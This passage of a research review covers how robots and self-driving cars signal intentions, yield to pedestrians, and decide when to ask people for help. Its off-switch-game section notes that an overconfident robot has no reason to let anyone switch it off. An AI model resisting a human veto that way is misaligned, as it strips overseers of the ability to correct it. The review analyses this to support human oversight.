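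These results don't show that the robot was deferential, because its planner relies on people to make room and the trial measured safety and efficiency, not who gave way to whom. The model is also of little use at a one-person doorway, where nobody can move aside far enough and the parties have to take turns. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that relies less on people making room. It predicts where it would get stuck or be in the way and steers around that area. This cut freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios, but it only works if the robot has somewhere else to go.

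### Breaking a standstill by committing early

When a robot and a person head straight for each other, neither side is better and a robot that waits for a reason to choose may never get one. Cathcart, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers*, built a controller that cannot stay undecided. It keeps a number z, the robot's "opinion", which is positive for passing on the left and negative for the right. The opinion changes at the rate

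dz/dt = −d × z + u × tanh(α × z + γ × h + b)

Here h is the side that the person's heading suggests, b is any built-in bias, and u is the robot's attention, which grows as the person approaches. The first term pulls the opinion back to neutral. The second strengthens any leaning the robot already has, and the tanh function limits this push.

If the person approaches head-on and the robot has no bias, h and b are zero. A small opinion z then changes at a rate of about (α × u − d) × z. A slight leaning, perhaps from sensor noise, fades when the attention u is below d/α and grows when it is above. In the head-on trials d was 0.5 and α was 0.1, so the critical attention was 5. At an attention of 4, the leaning fades. At 10, it doubles every 1.4 seconds, and at 50 about every 0.15 seconds.

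Attention passed 5 at about 9.4 metres. The robot and the person started 6.1 metres apart, so the robot had to choose almost at once. It then steered 30 or 45 degrees away from the direct line to its goal, depending on the setting.

Cathcart and colleagues ran 90 trials in which the person walked straight, bore left or bore right, and the robot was unbiased or favoured one side. The unbiased robot broke the deadlock every time. When the biased robot's side conflicted with the person's choice, the robot started towards that side, then switched to the one that suited the person. Senft and colleagues' robot did not make this switch. The 45-degree setting left people more room and made the robot's path at least 4% longer on average.

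The guarantee is only that the robot will choose a side. The robot may not have enough space to pass on that side, and it came closest to people who ignored it. *Socially-Aware Opinion-Based Navigation with Oval Limit Cycles* (2024) keeps the guarantee and adds a repulsive field around people to prevent collisions.

Cathcart and colleagues tested the controller in an open room 8 metres square, not at a doorway. The same mathematics could be used to choose between "go" and "wait", with a bias towards waiting and a sign change so that a person who advances shifts the robot towards waiting. Such a robot would defer by default and still decide in time to back up visibly, though the open-room trials don't show whether this would work.

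### After you

Deference can also cause a deadlock. The robot stops for the nurse, and the nurse stops and waves the robot through. Suppose each has a 10% chance of setting off in any given second. The chance that exactly one sets off is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, so they wait more than five seconds on average, and there is a 1% chance each second that both set off. If the robot instead backs up and waits, making its intention clear enough that the nurse has an 80% chance of going each second, the average wait falls to 1.25 seconds and they never set off together.

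A robot can also check whether its cue has worked. Fujioka, Liu and Kanda (2024), in *I Need to Pass Through!*, developed an algorithm that estimates from a person's reactions how well they understand the robot's intention, and adjusts the robot's movement to match. They tested it for six days in a shop with aisles 75 centimetres wide. The robot got through in 73.1% of cases with the algorithm, compared with 16.7% when it moved and then waited for people to make space. The test included only 50 customers in total, but the gap is large.

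Politeness can make a robot less likely to get through a narrow aisle. However, the figures count getting through as success, and a shop might prefer that customers go on browsing undisturbed. The method may be more useful in reverse, for checking whether a person has understood that the robot is giving way. If the nurse is still hesitating after the robot has backed up, she hasn't understood, and the robot should try something else, such as moving aside.

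Adding more signals may make people less likely to let a robot pass. Knight, Lee and colleagues had a robotic chair try to get past people who were doing a puzzle at a standing desk. People let it by in just under half of the trials, and they blocked it more when it over-communicated.

The nurse may also have understood and want the robot to go first. She can give up her priority, and a robot that keeps refusing only makes her wait longer. Once she has stepped back or waved it on, the robot can go through slowly, ready to stop if she changes her mind.

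## Lights, words, sounds, gaze and posture on robots and vehicles

A robot needs space to back away from a doorway, and people have to be watching to see it move. Explicit signals need no extra space and can carry a more specific message, such as which way the robot will turn. But people have to notice the signals and work out what they mean, and may then rely on them too much.

### One robot, four kinds of signal

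Most experiments test a light on one robot or a voice on another, so their results are hard to compare. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) used text, speech, lights and body posture on the same robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. They made 78 video clips of about ten seconds each, in which Spot was about to turn, set off, pass someone or deal with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In the posture clips, Spot leaned in the direction it would turn, and bowed, crouched or sat down to yield.

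Each of 210 people recruited online watched ten clips. After each clip, they predicted the robot's next action from a list of options and rated their confidence.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body posture | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

How sure people feel about a robot is a poor guide to whether they have understood it. Viewers chose from a list of six options, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Without a signal, they did no better than that, yet they rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. When the robot signaled with posture, the share of correct answers tripled, but confidence fell to 4.2.

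Text and speech would probably do worse in a real corridor than in the clips, where the robot's display was enlarged and viewers had nothing else to look at or listen to. The wording also helped. The robot displayed or spoke "TURNING LEFT" and one of the answers was "Turn Left", so viewers could match the words without thinking about the robot. No answer matched a crouch as closely. The phrase for giving way was "PEDESTRIAN CROSSING", which is less direct and sounds like a road sign. Because the averages combine turning with giving way, they don't show how well people understood that phrase.

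In clips of a robot, adding a second, matching signal to text, speech or lights did not make people's predictions more accurate. Conflicting signals, such as a display announcing a right turn while the body leaned left, made people less confident than matching signals did, but no less confident than having no signal. Their trust hardly changed. Designers therefore can't count on people becoming cautious when a robot's signals disagree.

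### Turn signals, turning heads and arrows on the floor

Light signals work much less well when people encounter them in person without an explanation. *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability* (Fernandez, John and colleagues, 2018) describes a wheeled robot at the University of Texas at Austin with yellow lights that flashed on the side it was about to move to, like a car's turn signal. In a pilot with 13 people, some thought the lights showed the robot's path. Others thought the robot was telling them which way to go, and following that instruction would put them in front of the robot.

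In the main experiment, 40 people each walked once down a mock hallway towards the robot. It signalled when they were 7 metres away and changed lanes at 2.75 metres, too late for them to respond to the movement itself. It always moved to the side people tended to choose. Half the participants had already seen it change lanes once at the far end of the hallway, where they didn't need to react. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group came into conflict with the robot.

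| | No lights | Lights |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier lane change | 10 | 9 |
| Earlier lane change in view | 7 | 2 |

The lights barely helped until participants had seen them in use, but one example was enough, even though nobody had told them to watch for it. Although the groups were small, the drop from nine conflicts to two is unlikely to be due to chance.

Such a demonstration is harder to arrange for strangers because, as Hart and colleagues point out, the robot has to recognise that someone is new and find an opportunity to show them the signal before it matters. A robot could instead flash its lights every time it turns, even when nobody is in the way, so that anyone watching learns what they mean.

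The same laboratory then tested a turning head shown on a screen, a cue people already know from each other. The head worked clearly better than the lights, but Hart and colleagues still recorded conflicts with 8 of the 16 people who saw it, compared with all 11 who saw the lights. The head turned by only 16.5 degrees, and its eyes did not move. A face on a flat screen can also seem to look straight at the viewer from any angle.

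People also had less time to react than in the earlier experiment, because this robot signalled at 4 metres instead of 7. If it again drove at 0.75 metres per second and people walked at 1.3, it changed lanes about 0.6 seconds after it began to signal. The head took 1.5 seconds to turn, so it would have been less than halfway round by then.

Some research favours lights over heads. Hetherington and Van der Loos (2021) cite a 2015 comparison in which flashing lights communicated a robot's intentions better than its gaze and made people more comfortable. A head probably helps only if people several metres away can easily see where it is pointing.

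An arrow projected onto the floor should be harder to misread, because it lies on the path the robot is about to take. Hetherington and Van der Loos showed 229 people videos of a robot that either projected a green arrow or flashed two orange lights. When the robot drove straight on at a junction, viewers rated the arrow as more socially acceptable in every version. When it turned, they rated the arrow clearly higher only if it showed the robot's immediate path.

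Turn signals have no setting for "straight on", so when the lights stay off, people can't tell whether the robot is going straight or just isn't signalling. An arrow can point ahead, but sunlight can wash it out and the robot or other objects can block it. The videos made both signals easier to read than they would be in practice, because the robot paused for five seconds at the junction to let viewers study them.

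### A robot that crouches

Posture can suggest deference without indicating any particular movement. *Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) compared two walking styles on a Spot robot. In the "dominant" style, the robot trotted on straight legs with its arm raised. In the "submissive" style, it crawled on bent legs with its arm tucked in. Each of 21 people met the robot 32 times, with half the encounters head-on in a corridor 1.2 metres wide and half where two paths crossed.

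Participants rated the submissive robot as slightly safer, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.2. Several found the tall robot intimidating, partly because they mistook the gripper on its raised arm for a face looking at them. But participants left about the same gap around both robots in the corridor, and posture had no detectable effect on who reached the crossing point first.

People in the corridor mostly walked around the robot whatever its posture, so they did most of the yielding even when its crouch made it look deferential. If a robot always crouches, people also can't tell from its posture whether it will give way on a particular occasion.

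A crouch could work as a signal for a single encounter, as in Cohen and colleagues' clips, but the robot would then have to change posture near someone. One of Hashimoto and colleagues' participants felt more threatened when the robot raised or lowered its head at the last moment. The same participant thought the crouching robot looked like an animal stalking its prey and did not expect it to move out of the way. A robot that crouches should probably do so while it is still some distance away.

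### What a vehicle should display

The literature on cars is much larger than that on robots. An external human-machine interface (eHMI) consists of lights, displays or sounds on the outside of a vehicle, used to communicate with people nearby. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) analyses 620 publications on eHMIs from 2014 to 2025, along with companies' designs and official rules. Most of the designs use lights or displays, but researchers have also tried animated eyes, mechanical arms and crosswalks projected onto the road.

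Earlier reviews of this research largely agree that a message should tell people what the vehicle is doing or about to do, and leave them to decide whether to cross. By that standard, a vehicle should signal "Stopping" rather than "Walk".

Yet people often find instructions easier to understand. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, 2026) cites a survey in which two thousand people judged the clarity of 28 designs and rated text addressed to the pedestrian clearest. It also cites a virtual-reality experiment in which people needed no training to understand text, unlike other displays. But a survey about clarity can't show how often a clear instruction would be wrong, such as "Walk" when another car is coming.

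Researchers still disagree about whether vehicles need external interfaces. Critics argue that pedestrians already judge a car mainly by how it moves, so they don't need anything to replace the driver's signals. They worry that a display will distract people from the car's speed and that people will come to depend on the display. Supporters reply that a display can replace a driver's eye contact and help people who misjudge the car's movement. It can also convey things that braking can't, such as whether a human is driving.

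Virtual-reality experiments tend to show clear benefits from these signals, while trials with physical prototypes give more mixed results. Many of the simulated scenes contain only one car and one pedestrian, so little distracts the pedestrian from a light on the bumper.

Tran and colleagues argue that how useful a display is depends on the place and the people. At some crossings, traffic lights already determine who goes first. A display is more useful in a shared space with no markings, or in a city where self-driving cars are new. They compare the dispute over displays to an older one over crossing signals that blind people can hear. Major organisations of blind people in the United States disagreed about whether these signals were necessary. Over time, the debate shifted to which junctions needed them and what form they should take.

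### Which signals reach the road

Carmakers have proposed a laser that spells "Stop!" for pedestrians and a car that shows them a smile. Few such ideas have come into regular use. Tran and colleagues found that by 2025, the companies running self-driving cars had mostly settled on simple lights and sounds.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, put a lighted dome on the roof in 2020 so that riders could find their car. By 2023, the dome could also display symbols warning that pedestrians were crossing or that riders were getting in or out. Waymo's cars could warn cyclists that a door was about to open and play audio alerts for emergency crews. In 2025, Waymo added the reversing beeps that the law requires. Its rival Zoox used coloured lights and ordinary turn signals. Mercedes-Benz obtained approval for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself. In China, Baidu's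 Apollo and Pony.ai relied mainly on the car's movement to signal.

None of these signals is an instruction to cross. Waymo's pedestrian symbol comes closest to indicating that the car is giving way, but it does so by depicting the scene.

Lighting rules severely limit more elaborate signals. Federal standards in the United States and Canada limit the colours, positions, brightness and flashing patterns of a vehicle's outside lamps. A United Nations regulation allows vehicles to project only white symbols onto the road, so a car covered by it could not project the green arrow from Hetherington and Van der Loos's videos.

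Rules written specifically for self-driving vehicles mostly concern lamps that identify them as self-driving. Singapore was the only country in the review with such a rule in force. It required vehicles to show a distinctive light in automated mode. China had drafted a standard for similar lamps, and the American engineering body SAE had published a recommended practice. The International Organization for Standardization was working on standards for pavement robots.

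The signal that regulators have come closest to accepting therefore shows whether a human is driving, but not whether the car will stop. In Millard-Ball's crossing game, self-driving cars also get some protection from looking like other cars, which this signal would remove.

Without a standard for yielding lights, similar lights can mean different things. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface*, Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues (2026) showed focus groups a cyan bar that glows steadily while the car drives, pulses while it yields and turns off once the car has stopped. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested a cyan band that blinks when the car yields, including after it has stopped. Someone used to the blinking band could conclude that a stopped car with its bar off was not waiting for them.

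People seem to want signals to be consistent, which they currently are not. For *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues, 2026), members of the public sketched signals and built on each other's ideas over several rounds. They consistently preferred familiar, standardised signals. The researchers then used videos to compare three designs. The design based on the public's most frequent suggestions was easier to interpret than both a more inventive one chosen with expert help and a combination of eyes and a light band taken from earlier research.

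### Why a car should not tell people to cross

A car's software has good information about its own plan and much less about everyone else's. This matters in one of the virtual-reality scenes from Colley and colleagues' experiment, where a pedestrian is waiting to cross a two-lane road. After 18 seconds, a self-driving car in the near lane stops and its light band signals that it is yielding, but the human-driven cars in the far lane keep going. In some trials, a cyclist also rides across the pedestrian's path.

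The light is accurate because the car is yielding. If the car displayed "You may cross" instead, a pedestrian who obeyed would walk past it into traffic that wasn't stopping. A signal about only the near car leaves the pedestrian with a reason to check the far lane. They may still not check, since an earlier virtual-reality experiment found that a yielding message in one lane can mislead people about the next.

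The 40 participants in Colley and colleagues' study took turns as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver. In all three roles, the light made them feel safer, trust the self-driving cars more and find the situation less demanding. This is evidence that one signal can serve different kinds of road user. But feeling safer can also put the pedestrian at risk, because the light gives no information about the far lane.

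An instruction can also mislead people it isn't meant for when several people can see it. Suppose a car is going to stop for a man at a crossing, and a woman is waiting at the kerb 15 metres before the crossing. If the car displays "You may cross", she could reasonably think the message is for her, although the car will drive past her before it stops. "Stopping" is safer because it doesn't imply that she can cross, but it still doesn't show where the car will stop.

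A projection could do this better. Xu and colleagues describe a design in which the car projects arrows onto the road ahead and then a line where it will stop. The woman could see that the line was beyond her. They also cite a comparison in which people preferred a road projection when the car had to deal with several pedestrians. Daylight would remain a problem, as it is for arrows on a pavement.

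Cumbal and colleagues cite research in which pedestrians' top priority was confirmation that the vehicle had detected them, ahead of what it intended to do. Such confirmation is risky on its own, because a pedestrian could take "I have seen you" to mean "I will stop for you" and step out in front of a car that has priority. A car that confirms detection should therefore also show clearly whether it will yield.

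### When the light is wrong

A vehicle's message about itself can also be false. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested how people respond when this happens. Sixty people walked around a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds and decided whether to cross a single-lane road as a self-driving car approached at 30 mph. A band of white light around the car pulsed to signal that the car would stop. The researchers explained the light beforehand and had made it brighter because some people in pilot tests overlooked it.

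By the 37th trial, each person had seen the light 18 times, and the car had yielded each time it appeared. On the 37th, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept driving at full speed. Of the 53 people in the analysis, 35% were on the road when it passed. These 53 people almost never stepped out when a car drove on without showing the light. The team had excluded seven others who often walked out in front of cars that weren't stopping.

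At 30 mph, a car covers 38 metres in 2.8 seconds. Crossing a road 4.2 metres wide takes about three seconds at a normal walking pace, so even someone who set off as soon as the light came on would not have reached the other side in time. Some people realised that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back. The virtual car hit others who were more than a metre into the road.

Eighteen correct signals in a row are limited evidence that a light is reliable, because a light that was wrong one time in twenty would still produce such a run about 40% of the time. In Millard-Ball's crossing game, with the losses used earlier, stepping out makes sense only if the car stops more than 999 times in 1,000. A pedestrian could not learn from a few weeks of crossings that a light was that reliable.

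Trust fell to about 2 out of 10 right after the failure, then recovered almost at once. Over the next 12 trials, it was only somewhat lower than before the failure. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite a similar result from 2019, when trust dropped after a car displayed a green walking symbol but kept going, and recovered as soon as the display was correct again.

The light then failed a second time, and this time people's responses depended on when it had normally come on. About half were used to seeing it one second before the car braked, and none of them stepped out. The rest were used to seeing it one second after braking began, and some of them did step out. The team had expected the opposite. The result suggests that people with the early light had learned from the first failure to wait and check whether the car was slowing. Those with the late light may have had too little time to learn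 this.

An early light is not safer overall, though. It encouraged people to cross sooner, and the two groups did about equally badly at the first failure, which a real pedestrian might not survive.

People may be more careful on a real road than in a simulator, where the car can't hurt them. The participants were also all between 18 and 35, and they had no engine noise to warn them. Even so, the experiment shows that a third of people can follow a light while the car's speed contradicts it.

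A working light can have the same effect. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might signal because it is stopping for somebody further down the road. They recommend teaching pedestrians that a signal may not be meant for them, but this teaching will never reach everyone. Wiring the light to the brakes, so that it cannot come on while the car keeps its speed, would be more dependable. This would have prevented the two failures in the experiment, although the car could still be braking for someone else.

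Little research examines what can go wrong with these signals. Tran and colleagues list 163 publications on light-based designs but only 14 on malfunctions, misleading signals, overtrust and similar failures.

### People who cannot see or hear the signal

Light bands and text displays are no use to blind pedestrians. Xu and colleagues cite a workshop in which blind people and people with low vision preferred speech to other sounds. A follow-up in virtual reality suggested that longer spoken messages reduced participants' mental effort. Waymo's cars can play a melody to help riders with low vision find them, but a blind person at the kerb can't tell from the melody whether the car will yield.

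Deaf pedestrians miss horns, reversing beeps and spoken requests to move, and they may depend more on drivers than hearing pedestrians do. In a field study that Xu and colleagues cite, deaf and hard-of-hearing people looked at approaching drivers and used hand gestures to ask them to slow down or stop. Without a driver, the car has to recognise these gestures and show that it has done so, and a display that shows only the car's plan does neither.

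Xu and colleagues tested visual signals and speech in virtual reality with 32 people, 16 of them deaf or hard of hearing. The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants spent more time looking at the car. Overall, both kinds of signal increased trust and made people feel safer, but only the visual signals led people to step into the road sooner and spend less time watching the car. Watching one car for less time helps a deaf person who is also looking out for other traffic, provided the signal is accurate.

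There is less research on wheelchair users, and one of the projects that Xu and colleagues describe involved only one wheelchair user in the design. Some needs are easy to foresee. A parked car may block a seated person's view of a display, and a wheelchair user may need extra time to reach a dropped kerb. The yielding vehicle should keep signalling and stay stopped until they are across. It should also stop clear of the dropped kerb, because no signal will help if the ramp is blocked.

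People with other disabilities may need different signals. In an online study of people with intellectual disabilities, also cited by Xu and colleagues, sounds alone worked less well than visual signals or a combination of the two. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon drew up 223 questions for assessing an external interface, many of them about accessibility. They advise against relying on differences in colour, which colour-blind people may miss, and against flashing lights, which can trigger seizures. Most turn signals and yielding lights, however, flash or pulse. Advice for one group can also conflict with advice for another. For example, they left out a recommendation to avoid high contrast because people with poor eyesight need high contrast.

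These conflicts are the best argument for using several channels, although the experimental evidence for it looks weak at first. In Cohen and colleagues' videos, adding a second signal that matched the first did not improve accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite virtual-reality experiments in which people preferred combined visual and sound signals, but also a video study in which combinations worked no better than single signals and some people found them overwhelming.

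Averages like these do not show the main benefit of combining signals, which is reaching people who would miss one of them. If 5 people in 100 cannot see a display and another 5 cannot hear a voice, either signal alone reaches 95 people, and both together reach all 100. An experiment that recruits only people who can see and hear will not find this gain, because either signal alone already reaches every participant.

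Adding more channels also has drawbacks. Spoken messages are hard to hear on a noisy street and could become confusing if every car used them. Vibrations worked well in Che and colleagues' experiment, but each pedestrian must carry a suitable device. A reasonable compromise is to keep the visual signal simple and add short spoken messages where a person may need them, such as at a crossing without traffic lights.

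Each channel has to make sense on its own, whichever ones a robot or vehicle combines. A deaf pedestrian who sees a yielding light will not hear a voice warning that another car is coming, so the car has to show important warnings as well as speak them.

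## Showing uncertainty and asking a person to decide

A yielding light signals a decision the vehicle has already made, but sometimes a machine has not decided, or the decision belongs to a person. A robot asked to put "the bowl" in the microwave may find two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. It can ask which one the person means, but every question interrupts someone, so its designers need to know when an answer is worth the interruption.

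### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much an action is worth to them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, an outcome valued at zero.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the average result is

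0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

If it waits, a person who knows which case applies will allow the good action and stop the bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is therefore worth up to 4.8, which is the average loss that the veto prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting for the person to decide is never worse for a robot than acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, so an overconfident one has no reason to let anybody stop it. Designers can't solve this by making a robot doubt everything, because in the team's calculations a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

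### When people err or tire

The figure of 4.8 is for a person who knows whether the action is good. As an example of a person who doesn't, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an unaccompanied toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car, and say it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. They then stop some good actions, which loses 0.6 × 10 × e on average, and allow some bad ones, which loses 0.4 × 12 × e. If the interruption itself costs c, asking is worth

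4.8 − 10.8 × e − c

| Person's error rate | Value of asking if interruptions are free | Value if each interruption costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.80 | 3.80 |
| 10% | 3.72 | 2.72 |
| 30% | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| 45% | −0.06 | −1.06 |

Tired people may not err equally in both directions. After forty questions, someone may approve everything, as often happens with approval prompts in software. Waiting then produces the same 1.2 as acting, so the interruption is wasted. The off-switch game doesn't model this fatigue because it has only one decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, but a designer still has to find out how the error rate changes over a shift.

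Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put a price on each question. Their simulated robot arm has failed at a task and can either try the repair it thinks is right or ask someone what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one 11 and a question 3. The simulated person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

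acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

Asking has the lower penalty when p is below about 0.59. If the penalty for a question is 6, that threshold drops to 0.24, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

The six open vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not follow this rule. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, regardless of the penalty for asking. Llama-3.2 asked in only 19 to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better. Designers can also measure how often a model is right and calculate the threshold for asking separately, instead of relying on the model to judge when to ask.

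### From scores to a question

A single accuracy figure for a whole type of task doesn't tell a robot which of its instructions are ambiguous. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. Their system, KnowNo, works in four steps:

1. **Calibration.** The team collects example tasks, 400 in their experiments, and labels the correct next action in each. The language model scores the possible actions, and the team records the score of the correct one.
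2. **Threshold.** The designer chooses a success rate, such as 85%. The threshold is the score that the correct action reached in just over 85% of the examples, or 341 of the 400.
3. **Plausible actions.** In a new situation, the model proposes four actions, and the system adds "an option not listed here". It keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold.
4. **Decision.** If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose between them. It also asks if none remains.

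In the usual notation, each example has an error score of 1 minus the score of its correct action. The 341st smallest error score is q, and the threshold is 1 − q, so a threshold of 0.25 means that q is 0.75. (The team calibrates slightly more strictly than this, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.)

Suppose a nurse tells a robot to leave a tray "by the window". The robot's model assigns 0.55 to the bedside table, 0.30 to the trolley and 0.15 to the windowsill. If the robot considers only options that score above a threshold of 0.25, the table and the trolley remain, so it asks, "The table or the trolley?" If the scores were 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, it would go straight to the table. A hospital that required a higher success rate would need a lower threshold. At 0.10, the robot would offer all three places in the first case and two in the second.

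The guarantee is an average over all tasks like those in the calibration set, including the ones where the robot asks. It is much weaker for the tasks where the robot acts alone. Suppose the robot asks in 60 tasks out of 100 and the person always picks the right option. All 15 permitted failures could then be among the other 40 tasks, so the robot could be wrong more than a third of the time when it doesn't ask.

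The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. If they chose wrongly in one of every ten of those 60 tasks, the success rate could fall from 85% to 79%. The threshold also doesn't depend on how much harm a mistake would do. The robot asks when two options score 0.55 and 0.30 and acts when one scores 0.80, whether it is choosing a place for a tray or a bowl for the microwave. The off-switch calculation takes this harm into account, so a designer could use it to make the robot ask before any dangerous action, even if only one option remains.

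### Asking less often

KnowNo's first results, with Google's PaLM 2 model, now serve mainly as a baseline. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. With a target success rate of 75%, its plans were right 76% of the time, compared with 41% when it could not ask a person for help. It asked at 58% of steps, while a simpler method, which kept adding options until their scores reached a set total, asked at 72%. But KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials.

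A mobile robot in an office kitchen planned correctly 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action, not its execution, so the robot can still drop a bowl it was right to pick up.

Later work has mostly tried to get the same reliability from fewer questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) does this by changing how the language model is trained. Ordinary training raises the score of the correct action. CoFineLLM adds a penalty when both the correct action and a rival score above the threshold, which lowers the rival's score. The model needed help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, and both versions completed 98.7% of missions correctly. With unfamiliar objects and layouts, the help rates were 6% and 11.7%. The model was small and worked in a grid world with six possible moves, so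 these percentages are not comparable with KnowNo's.

*PACT* (2026) compared ways for a robot to help people over several days and found that asking more often did not reliably improve its help. Two learned policies did well on accuracy while asking fewer questions than a model that followed written examples. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) reports better accuracy per question than a version of KnowNo at finding objects that match a description. That version relied on the model's self-reported confidence, which was hardly better than chance for choosing what to ask about. The result may therefore reflect the weakness of self-reported confidence more than a weakness in KnowNo.

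### Motion that reveals a guess

A robot can sometimes let a person correct it without asking a question. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. If a box of tissues and a cup stand close together, the shortest paths to them look much alike. The person can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly, so they keep steering.

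Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, apply legible motion to this problem. The robot estimates from the joystick movements how likely each object is, then rates its own possible movements by

legibility = log (likelihood of the movement if the person wants the object the robot has guessed ÷ likelihood if they want the closest alternative)

A movement three times as likely for the tissues as for the cup scores about 1.1, and one equally likely for both scores 0. The robot weighs this score against progress towards the object.

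The robot also adjusts how much control it takes. The person's input normally makes up 60% of the combined movement, but this can fall to 20% when the robot is both confident and close to the object. When the robot is 80% confident and halfway between the distances where control starts and stops shifting, the person's share is 50%. If the person lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

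In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that were almost in line. The program paused halfway and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| Weight on legibility | Said the robot understood | Named its guess correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 54% |
| Medium | 96% | 96% |
| High | 99% | 99% |

Without legible motion, people did little better than guessing between the two targets. The high setting added almost nothing to the medium one, and some participants found it too assertive.

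Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion raised their average rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10 and reduced their joystick input by 27%, but each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The team didn't stop the arm to ask people what they thought it had inferred, because this could have been unsafe, so the evidence that people understood the robot's guess correctly comes only from the simulation.

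Neither experiment tested whether people could tell how sure the robot was. The formula favours a clear movement towards the most likely object, even if that object is only slightly more likely than the next. If the probabilities were 55% and 45%, the robot would still exaggerate its path, and the only sign of doubt would be that it left the person more control. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, but they warn that its stronger push could make the mistake harder to override.

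To show that it can't do something, the robot needs a different movement from the hesitation gestures used at doorways, which suggest that it could still go ahead. Stopping beside a heavy crate would be as ambiguous as stopping at a doorway. The robot could instead grip the crate, make a small, slow attempt to lift it, then let go and move back. This would show what it was trying to do and that it had failed, though perhaps not why. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, image classifiers identified the cause of a failed grasp only about 55% of the time, because weight, friction and grip strength are hard to see on camera. If human observers have the same difficulty, the robot should add a few words, such as "too heavy for me". An attempted lift would be unwise near someone's feet.

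### "I'm not sure"

Small differences in wording, even between "pretty sure" and "quite sure", can greatly change how much people rely on a language model. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's".

A good warning should make people reject wrong answers and keep accepting right ones. Making them rely less on every answer is easy and not very useful. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested warnings with 404 people who answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's confidence in the system and how often they agreed with it. Accounts of the effect on accuracy conflict. According to a summary of the paper on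 the model-sharing site Hugging Face, these phrases reduced over-reliance and led to more accurate answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, write that acceptance fell in the same experiment but accuracy did not improve.

Poelitz and colleagues' own experiment separates right answers from wrong ones. It uses recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI model, GPT-4.1, tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can see the finished pattern but not the pieces. The team showed 210 people some of these moves and asked whether they would accept them.

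The last column of the table applies these acceptance rates to the off-switch example, where acting without asking is worth 1.2. A move that people did not accept counts as zero.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Value in the off-switch example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's usual message | 79% | 78% | 0.98 |
| Message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 1.98 |
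| Description, plus doubt expressed on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 2.67 |
| Description, plus doubt expressed when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 1.20 |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 2.44 |

With the usual message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones, so asking them was worse than not asking. Describing the chosen piece doubled the value of their answers. Well-placed expressions of doubt helped further, but the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them, which no working system can do. When they used the model's own uncertainty to decide where to express doubt, the benefit disappeared. When the message expressed doubt about a correct move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

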